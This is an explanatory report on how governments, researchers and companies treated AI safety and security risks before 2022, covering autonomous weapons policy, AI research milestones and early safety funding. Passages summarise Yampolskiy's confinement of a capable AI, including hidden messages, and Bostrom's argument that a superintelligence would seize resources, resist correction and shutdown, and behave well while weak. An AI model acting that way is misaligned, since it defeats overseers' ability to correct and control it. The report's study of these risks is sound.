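# Government and industry awareness of AI safety and security risks before 2022

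## AI and the concern about it around 2011

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks usually thought to need intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or driving a car. Between about 2011 and the end of 2021, governments, international bodies and companies came to see it as a matter of safety and security. Defence ministries encountered the subject through weapons, transport regulators through driverless cars, and parliaments through inquiries into robotics. This report covers nine cases, some domestic, some regional and some global. For each, it describes who raised the concern, what anyone had done about it by the end of 2016 and by the end of 2021, and how well the judgements of the time have held up.

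### What the words mean

The plainest official definitions of AI from the period are in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across the US government. The council said that practitioners had no single definition of AI. It also noted that people may count a problem as AI until somebody solves it, and then call the solution routine data processing.

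The AI of the time was narrow AI, built for one kind of task, such as playing a board game, labelling photographs or choosing advertisements. A narrow system can beat every human at its task and be useless at anything else. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Nobody had built one in 2016. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, though individual guesses ranged from 2030 to centuries away. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

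Most of the progress came from machine learning. To build an older "expert system", programmers worked with specialists to write their rules into code. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a statistical procedure finds the rule. The council gave the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past attempts, labels each one fraudulent or honest, and sets some of them aside. It then picks a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers (parameters), and a score for how well the model's output fits the labels. Training means adjusting the parameters to raise that score. Finally, the company tests the model on the examples it set aside to see whether the rule works on new log-ins.

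Deep learning is machine learning with a neural network of many layers. Each layer consists of simple units that combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on the result. In image recognition, the first layer might detect simple patterns in the pixels, the second might detect combinations of those patterns, and so on, sometimes through more than a hundred layers. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of writing to predict and produce text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (HISTORY.com editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*).

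Two properties of these systems recur in the cases. First, even very accurate models can fail in ways their makers do not expect. The council pointed out that a model can confidently label an image as a particular object when a person sees only random noise. Second, engineers usually cannot give a simple reason why a model works. They can inspect every number in it, but there may be hundreds of millions of them.

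### Safety, security and reach

Safety here means freedom from unintended harm. It would be a safety failure, for example, if a delivery robot behaved well in the laboratory but injured someone on a crowded pavement because it met something that was missing from its training data. The council described the general problem as moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world" outside. Security means protection against hostile acts, including attacks made with AI, attacks on AI systems and military threats between states. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) gave the early example of malware that learns about a particular person or organisation over a long time and then secretly does something damaging. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case at the time.

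The distinction between safety and security matters because the remedies differ. Testing and human override help against accidents, but an attacker adapts to the tests. One weakness can still belong to both categories. Mislabelling the noise images is a safety problem, and it becomes a security problem when somebody starts making such images on purpose. People also worried about risks outside these two categories. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists structural risks, inequality and discrimination alongside accident and misuse risks. Inequality and discrimination come up in many of the same documents, but this report covers them only where they affect safety or security.

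The cases also differ in reach. A domestic implication, such as who pays when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, falls within one country, whose own law can deal with it. A regional implication concerns a group of states that make rules together. For example, a manufacturer selling the same car across the European Union needs rules that hold in every member state. No country or region can settle a global implication alone. If one army fields weapons that select their own targets, its rivals have a reason to do the same, regardless of their own laws.

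### Where the concern stood

The best record of what mainstream AI researchers thought just before 2011 comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. One group studied long-term outcomes and loss of control, a second studied nearer-term problems, and a third studied ethics and law.

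The panel's members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a large-scale loss of control. They suggested outreach to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But they agreed that researchers should do more work on how to predict and check everything a complex program might do, so that fewer of its actions would come as a surprise. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could do technical work to assess how likely one was.

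The nearer-term groups had more concrete aims. They wanted systems that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty to people, and smooth handovers between automated and human control. They discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm that nobody foresaw, and they named medical treatment and weapons targeting as decisions that machines might one day make or advise on. They also recommended work on defences against criminals and hostile governments before there was any evidence of an attack. Governments took up most of these concerns over the following decade. The panel, however, addressed its recommendations to scientists. It called for research and outreach, and did not propose new laws or a public body.

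The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman liked the symbolism but rejected the parallel. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to modify genes and had recently been under a moratorium, while AI had made gradual progress that its own scientists openly described as "somewhat disappointing". The panel's lack of urgency therefore depended in good part on the field's slow progress, and would last only as long as progress stayed slow. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a much longer-running project back to the panel's study.

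Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the radical scenarios far more seriously. At a conference in 2011 he proposed a new field called "AI safety engineering", in a paper later published as Yampolskiy (2013), *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*. He criticized machine ethics, the effort to give machines moral principles. He complained that most of its literature was philosophy about which moral code to install, a debate that could never end because people do not share one code. He wanted computer scientists to build machines that were safe and law-abiding by design.

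He described research on confinement, which would keep a very capable system in a sealed environment and treat its possible escape as a computer security problem. People would ask it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist might have two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and no reason to prefer either. She could ask the machine which to test first. The answer fits in a single bit, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message, and a person could have given the same answer by tossing a coin. If the answer is wrong, the cure comes three years late. The argument works for that question, but few useful questions are like it, and people would build such a machine to get answers they could not reach themselves.

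Yampolskiy set the field a "grand challenge" on self-improving systems. Each generation should produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders can check, and the safeguards should survive thousands of generations of redesign. He conceded that some people thought this impossible, since a single bug, or even a hardware fault, could void every guarantee. He considered research on narrow tasks such as sorting mail acceptable, but research towards AGI unethical. Most drastically, he proposed that expert boards like those in medicine review research proposals and deny funds to, or ban, work that might lead to AGI, with an exception for work on safety mechanisms. He did not say who should set up the boards or how they should tell narrow research from general. The lack of a test looks more serious in hindsight, because a board in 2011 could easily have classed a program that predicts the next word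 as narrow AI.

The 2011 paper does not list past AI failures, though accounts of it sometimes say it does. The list appeared five years later in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), whose second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably a joke. That paper also predicted that failures would grow steadily more frequent and more serious.

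Outside university computer science departments, a few small institutes worked on long-term risk. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a "friendly" self-improving AI and later to reduce the risk of an unfriendly one. The Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2005, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute by 2012. Much of the money came from the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. The work had close ties to transhumanism, a movement to enhance human beings with technology, which did not help its reputation among mainstream AI researchers. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that warnings of risk had come from outside AI and that researchers had found them too alarmist.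 The two groups came together properly only later, notably at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

### Two results that changed minds

The first surprise came from an image recognition contest. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and the organisers of its annual competition gave entrants about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, to train on. The usual measure was the "top-5" error rate, the share of images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. The team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that the basic network had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards.

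The margin was startling partly because the team's program had learned from examples, which most vision researchers believed would never be enough without careful hand-design by someone who understood the task. In a prologue they added later, the Toronto researchers recalled that a leading conference had rejected an earlier paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks and so, supposedly, taught nothing about how to design a vision system. The ideas behind the Toronto network went back to the 1980s, but researchers had lacked the labelled data and computing power they needed. The team's experiments suggested that results would improve simply as more of both became available. The best error rate did fall, from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council, compared with about 5% for people.

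This undercut the AAAI panel's reason for calm. Selman wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view in the five years since, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. The main cause he gave was that machine perception had begun to work. As late as 2005, the driverless car Stanley, built by his fellow panellist Thrun, had driven "blind". Now decades of work on planning and reasoning could be combined with systems that saw and heard. He added that many researchers had abandoned neural networks and had not seen the advance coming. The evidence is one man's slides rather than a survey, but he had co-chaired the panel and was describing his own profession. He also reported that the change had produced no consensus on what to do.

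The second event reached a far larger audience. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in a five-game Go match in Seoul. Computers had beaten the best chess player in 1997, largely by calculating moves, but Go has too many possibilities for that method. Fortune (2016) put the number of possible moves above the number of atoms in the universe. AlphaGo combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error towards a reward. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo AI wins astounding 4-1 victory against Lee Sedol* (2016), many researchers had thought such a win was years or even decades away.

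In the account that Google published after the match, DeepMind's staff wrote that AlphaGo's result had come "to everyone's surprise, including ours". They calculated that a human player would have had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Lee played an equally improbable move in the fourth game and won it. Tens of millions of people in China watched the live streams. DeepMind also said that it was still a long way from AGI, which was right because AlphaGo was a narrow system that could only play Go.

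The South Korean government mostly concluded from the AlphaGo match that it was falling behind in AI. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) recounts that two days after the match, the government announced an investment of 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI, including a research centre with Samsung, LG and other companies. President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with teaching the country the importance of AI "before it is too late", by which she meant too late to compete. Several of the cases depend on the difference between taking AI seriously and taking its risks seriously.

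### A scale for the cases

A weapons directive, a parliamentary report and a company's decision can be compared on a four-level scale of how much each actor committed in response to the concern.

| Level | What the actor does | Typical forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | Says that a risk exists or how people ought to behave | Speech, open letter, set of principles |
| Inquiry | Studies the risk | Hearings, expert panel, official report |
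| Commitment | Gives the risk money, staff or an institution | Research grant, safety team, new public body |
| Binding rule | Makes law or an enforceable order | Statute, regulation, order to report accidents |

Each case has two ratings on this scale, one for the end of 2016 and one for the end of 2021. Each rating is the highest level that anyone involved had reached on safety or security by then. South Korea's trillion won would not count as a commitment, because its declared purpose was to develop AI. Soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and codes that no court or regulator can enforce, counts as a statement however many states sign it. Binding rules include statutes and also rules that a government imposes on its own officials, such as the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The scale measures the form of a response and is a poor guide to its quality, since a careful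 inquiry can do more good than a badly drafted law.

This report stops before 2022 so that it predates ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. OpenAI released it as a free research preview on 30 November 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). Anything officials wrote after the release may have been influenced by it, so later documents are poor evidence of who had seen the issue coming. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in a staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week was 100,000. It passed one million in five days. Within a year, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and both Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes.

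This report stops at the end of 2021, eleven months before that influence began. An official writing about AI risk in 2021 could still have seen a language model at work, because GPT-3 had been available since 2020.

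## Autonomous weapons: the Pentagon directive of 2012 and the Geneva talks

Autonomous weapons were the first AI issue to be both covered by a national rule and discussed in a United Nations forum. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human action. The armed drones of 2012 were not autonomous in this sense, because a person at a screen still picked each target. The concern grew out of the spread of drones and the expectation that armies would eventually remove that operator. It did not depend on deep learning, whose breakthrough at the ImageNet contest came only in autumn 2012.

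### A report, a directive and a campaign

On 19 November 2012, before the Pentagon issued its directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released *Losing Humanity*, a report calling on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons, which no one had yet built. According to Stop Killer Robots' summary of the report, some military and robotics experts thought such weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years.

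Two days later Ashton Carter, the US deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09. It was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons announced by any country, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. Two days was far too little time to write the directive in response to the earlier report. A Pentagon working group had drafted the text. Paul Scharre led the group, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary on a later version of the directive.

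The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch, began work in London on 23 April 2013. Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* describes a steering committee of nine non-governmental organisations. The same month, Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to the UN Human Rights Council as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, issued his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). He defined "lethal autonomous robotics" in almost the same words as the Pentagon, and asked states to pause development, be open about how they review new weapons, and join an international debate.

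Heyns presented the report on 30 May. In a UN press release reproduced by Lawfare, he contrasted drones, where a person decides to kill, with robots whose on-board computers would decide whom to target. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* records this as the first time states had discussed the subject in an international forum. In November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the 117 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. The subject had gone from a campaigners' report to a diplomatic agenda in just a year, though the states had promised only a few days of discussion.

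### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classifies weapons by what the human operator does, not by how sophisticated the machine is. If a pilot fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft, the missile is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself and the pilot may be unable to call it back. A missile that flies to an area and looks for anything resembling a tank is autonomous. If an operator watches and can stop the attack, the missile is still autonomous, but the directive calls it "human-supervised". Software that finds possible targets and leaves the choice to a person, as the Pentagon's Project Maven later did with drone video, is semi-autonomous.

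Every weapon in either class must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the drafters did not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper of 2018 that calls it a flexible term, which can vary in meaning with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. The primer adds that human judgement does not mean manual control, though it is commonly misread that way. A commander can supply it by deciding when, where and why to launch the weapon, which can then do the rest. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator watching over a dozen weapons would meet the standard, a question the directive does not answer.

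The directive's testing rules are more concrete. Engineers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for instructions. If anyone changes the software after the first operational tests, engineers must repeat the tests to show that the safety features still work, and must identify any new states the weapon can enter and examine how it behaves in them. The Congressional Research Service notes that a weapon that changes through machine learning would also need retesting. The directive's list of possible failures includes both safety problems (coding errors and malfunctions) and security threats (jamming, decoys, cyber attacks and supply chain tampering).

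How much approval a weapon needs depends on what its makers intend it for.

| Intended use | Example | Approval in the 2012 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous, attacking only what a person has selected | Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Ordinary procurement rules |
| Human-supervised, defending a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack, never selecting people as targets | Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Ordinary procurement rules |
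| Autonomous, applying non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment | Some electronic jamming | Ordinary procurement rules |
| Anything else | A drone that hunts for tanks by itself | Senior review, twice |

Under a condition in the first row, an armed drone must not pick new targets for itself if its radio link fails.

Weapons in the last row need the approval of three people: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. Before formal development starts, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement and keeps the risk of failure low, that the weapon can break off an attack, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, they go through much the same list again, this time looking at test results, trained operators and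 a finished legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive any of these requirements except the legal review for "urgent military operational need", a phrase that the directive does not define.

The directive leaves out mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles. It also applies only to the Defense Department, so it did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which ran its own drone strikes. In 2016 the White House recommended a single policy for the whole government, but Human Rights Watch found in 2023 that none existed.

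A Pentagon spokesperson stated in 2019 that no weapon had been "required to undergo" the review, and the Congressional Research Service reported the same year that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Human Rights Watch quotes both statements in its analysis of the 2023 revision. The research service explained that the United States was not known to be developing weapons of the kind the review covers. The prospect of the review may have deterred developers, or they may have kept their designs within the semi-autonomous category. Human Rights Watch complained that it was unclear even who decides whether a weapon needs reviewing. The public record is thinner after 2019, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons or the review. There is therefore no public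 evidence of how this central safeguard works in practice.

### Restraint or permission

Human Rights Watch at first saw the directive as a restraint. Its 2013 review called the policy "in effect a moratorium" under which, for up to ten years and subject to waivers, the Pentagon could develop or use fully autonomous weapons only if they applied non-lethal force. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a memorandum to the Geneva delegates from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, described the directive in much the same way.

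Mark Gubrud responded within a week of the signing, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wanted a ban. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), he wrote that the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the campaigners' demands. He thought it presumed that the United States would use these weapons, and he pointed to the passage instructing commanders to use them in accordance with the directive. In *US killer robot policy* (2013), his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he complained that people had "widely misperceived" the policy as cautious.

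Gubrud was right about the wording. After listing three exempt uses, the directive provides a route to approval for everything else, and it puts no kind of weapon off limits. Reading it as a moratorium means treating the three exempt uses as the only ones allowed. The ten-year limit was a standard rule rather than a pause for reflection, since every Pentagon directive has to be updated or cancelled within ten years, as Human Rights Watch itself later noted. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using these weapons.

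The 2012 directive allowed an officer to pursue a tank-hunting drone, but only if three very senior officials signed off on it twice. The revision of January 2023 offers some indirect evidence that the difficulty of getting approval mattered. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) added a flow chart showing which weapons need review and a working group to advise on it. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought these additions made a vague process clear enough to follow. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, took the revision as a "green light" to commanders and project managers. If so, the old vagueness had presumably held some of them back, though nobody has named a project that it stopped.

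### How the convention works

States concluded the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as incendiaries or mines, and each state chooses which protocols to accept. Campaigners like the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers because states banned those weapons before any army relied on them. The members meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. When they want to study a new weapon, they set up a group. Much of the argument in Geneva has been about its mandate, which fixes how many days the group may meet and what it should produce.

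The members decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if no state objects. Nobody can outvote the military powers, so they have less reason to stay away, and a protocol they accepted would bind the armies most likely to have the weapons. But a single state can block a mandate, cut the number of days or strike a sentence from a report. A government that wants no treaty can avoid saying so by agreeing to keep talking. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions eventually gave up on the convention and concluded treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008, neither of which the United States, Russia or China has joined.

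### From informal meetings to guiding principles

Eighty-seven states attended the first meeting of experts in May 2014, 90 attended the second in April 2015, and 94 attended the third a year later. The meetings were informal, and delegates heard from lawyers, engineers and soldiers but had no power to negotiate. The rise in attendance shows that governments took an interest, but not that they were moving closer to agreement.

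AI researchers joined the debate between the second and third meetings. In July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than a thousand people had already signed it, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades", much sooner than the forecast campaigners had quoted in 2012.

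The letter also made a different case from the human rights groups. It said little about the law of war and argued mainly that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare materials, only cheap parts and software, so once a major power began making them they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter noted that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and suggested that most AI researchers felt the same about autonomous weapons.

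In December 2016 the convention's review conference agreed to replace the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. By the end of that year the case had reached "binding rule" on the four-level scale, but solely because of the Pentagon's directive, since the United Nations talks had reached only "inquiry".

The formal group first met in November 2017. Two years later, the convention's members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these, the law of war applies in full to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should assess the legality of new weapons and guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. Much of this restated law that states already accepted. The members left open the hard question of how much control a person must keep, agreeing only that human-machine interaction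 should ensure compliance with the law and that its form could vary.

Most campaigners wanted to require "meaningful human control", while the United States repeatedly objected to the word "control" and preferred "judgment". China announced in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real design would qualify. Among other conditions, the weapon had to be impossible to switch off once launched. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, but it won little support, according to Human Rights Watch. The review conference that December agreed to more days of talks but gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

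At the end of 2021 the case still rated as "binding rule" on the scale because of the 2012 directive, which the Pentagon had renewed in 2017 without changing its substance. Five more years of diplomacy had not raised that rating, since the formal group in Geneva was still an inquiry and the guiding principles were only a statement.

### A ban or existing law

Both sides in Geneva accept that international humanitarian law, the law of war, covers autonomous weapons. The law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Supporters of a ban doubt that a machine can make such judgements. A weapon might correctly identify a tank but fail to account for the crowded clinic beside it.

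The usual reply is that legal duties fall on people, and that the commander makes the judgement at launch, as with any missile, by choosing where and when to send the weapon. This argument is convincing for a weapon that patrols an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but much less so for one that roams a city for a week, because nobody can weigh in advance what it will meet there. Its strength depends largely on how much time and space the commander gives the weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 revision took a small step toward limiting both by requiring weapons to stay within an intended area as well as an intended time.

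Campaigners also argue that after an unlawful killing there may be nobody to punish. The commander did not choose the victim, the programmer could not foresee the situation, and it makes no sense to put a machine on trial. Governments answer that the people who order an attack are responsible, and the directive requires them to act with care and within the law. But war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. A commander who used an approved weapon as instructed, and did not expect it to do what it did, might well have committed no crime.

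The main argument against a ban is humanitarian. The US government argued in a March 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians. That may well be true of the individual functions, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave most of the benefit available, because the same software can help a person who makes the final choice. The argument is strongest where there is no time or no radio link for a person to choose, but mistakes are also hardest to stop in those conditions. Human Rights Watch argued that it would be very difficult to prove a fully autonomous weapon safe by testing, because nobody can reproduce in advance an enemy who changes tactics.

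Opponents of a new treaty argue that it is unnecessary because indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. Supporters reply that general rules let each government judge its own weapons, and that a specific ban attaches a stigma, as with blinding lasers. A ban would be hard to verify, because the difference between a drone that needs an operator's permission to attack and one that does not may be a few lines of code, which an inspector cannot see from outside. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that a Turkish-made drone used in Libya the year before could attack without a data link to its operator. Outsiders have never been able to establish whether it did.

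American officials have said that they may have to build autonomous weapons if competitors do. Human Rights Watch conceded as early as 2013 that one country's self-restraint might not last under such pressure, and argued that this was why a treaty should bind every state. A defence ministry that expects others to cheat would see the same pressure as a reason not to sign. The two sides disagree more about whether a treaty would hold than about the weapons themselves, and the evidence from treaties on other weapons is mixed.

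### What has happened since 2021

Human Rights Watch feared that the Pentagon would let its directive lapse, but the Pentagon revised it in 2023. The revision added five ethical principles for AI and required a new review when a weapon's algorithms or targets change substantially. It also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and dropped the wording that had barred officials from waiving the legal review, though another paragraph still requires that review. The boundary of full autonomy is too blurred to say whether the 2012 or the 2015 forecast was closer. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that fully autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread development", while NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, written a few months later, describes missiles and drone swarms that can reach their targets with minimal human input.

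The directive is under revision again. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days as part of a drive to speed up military use of AI. That month a Senate committee approved a bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reports that the bill does not define such judgment, so the gap that critics found in 2012 remains.

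Supporters of a treaty had high hopes for the November 2026 review conference in Geneva. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish a year sooner. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules.

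The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Stanciuc attributes the failure to Russia (*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026), while JURIST also blames the United States (*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The experts have until 2028 to work out an instrument, and the conference left open whether it will be legally binding. States that want a binding treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did over landmines, but the countries most likely to build the weapons probably would not join.

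## Researchers and companies, 2014 to 2016

The researchers who signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons wanted governments to restrain their militaries. By then, some of them were also asking what their own laboratories should do. Between 2014 and 2016, the concerns of a few small institutes reached the companies building the most capable systems. Those companies began to spend money on the problem, though much less than their announcements suggested.

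### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported on 26 January 2014 that Google was buying the company and had agreed to set up an ethics board. Google confirmed the purchase the next day but not the price, which press reports put at $400 million to $500 million (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* describes the board as a reported condition of the sale, though its writer admitted having no idea what that meant.

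Google did not publish the names of the board's members, and later reporting clarified little. Suleyman had pushed harder for the board than DeepMind's other leaders, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. But when journalists asked him about it in 2016, he said that the board would concentrate on fully general systems and that the risks that prompted it were decades away. Nature World News (2016) reported that Google was also building a team of academics, economists and lawyers to work on the issue, with three or four members so far.

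The board met at least once, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and another investor, Reid Hoffman, heard DeepMind describe its plans and then backed a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed. The episode suggests a practical difficulty with such boards, because outsiders who know enough to oversee a laboratory may also be able to compete with it.

In 2019 the Economist's magazine 1843 reported, citing one anonymous source, that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, under which the board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* recounts the report and mentions a rumour that all three founders sat on the board, in which case they would have been overseeing themselves. DeepMind's managers spent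 years negotiating for a separate legal structure, until Google ended the talks in spring 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. They would have had less reason to seek one if they already had firm control of their most important technology, though the agreement may have covered only a future AGI.

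### *Superintelligence* and the public warnings

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that machines as capable as people could become far more capable, perhaps quickly. Intelligence does not give a machine good goals, so a superintelligence might pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, more resources would help it succeed and being switched off would make it fail, so it would have reasons to take control and resist correction, even without malice. Bostrom concluded that designers must solve this "control problem" before they build such a machine, because they might not get a second attempt.

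One view was that if capabilities grew slowly, engineers could find bad goals in weak systems and fix them, as they do with other technologies. Bostrom answered that a system with bad goals might behave well while it was weak enough to be corrected, so good test results would be poor evidence of safety. Nobody could test either view in 2014.

The book reached the public mostly through famous readers and sympathisers. Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" that August, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects that will stop an AI* (2015) quotes both. Newspapers tended to illustrate such remarks with killer robots from films. World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), an essay published the same month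 as Hawking's warning, tried to correct this impression. It said human-level AI was unlikely within two decades and would probably arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It argued that safety research should start early because it would take several decades, and warned of human extinction as a side effect of a machine's work, not of a machine that would "wake up" and hate people.

### Puerto Rico and the first grants

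In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and worried outsiders together in Puerto Rico. The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the volunteer organisation in 2014. It asked the participants to sign an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". An accompanying twelve-page list of research priorities divided the technical work into four areas: verification (whether a system meets its specification), validity (whether a system that meets its specification could still behave in unwanted ways), security (protection against attacks) and control (whether people can still fix a system that they built wrong).

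More than 150 people had signed when the institute published the letter on 12 January. They included DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Bart Selman, whose AAAI panel had played down such risks in 2009, also signed. So did Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle and thought the press was maligning the field. Tegmark had wanted a text that both camps could accept, and he got one, so a signature is very weak evidence of what the signatory thought of superintelligence.

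Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. Most of it was for technical work and the rest was for law, economics, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Musk advised (CSER, 2015). Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the institute announced awards totalling about $7 million to 37 of them (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The institute had set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for the round and kept the other $4 million for later. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded.

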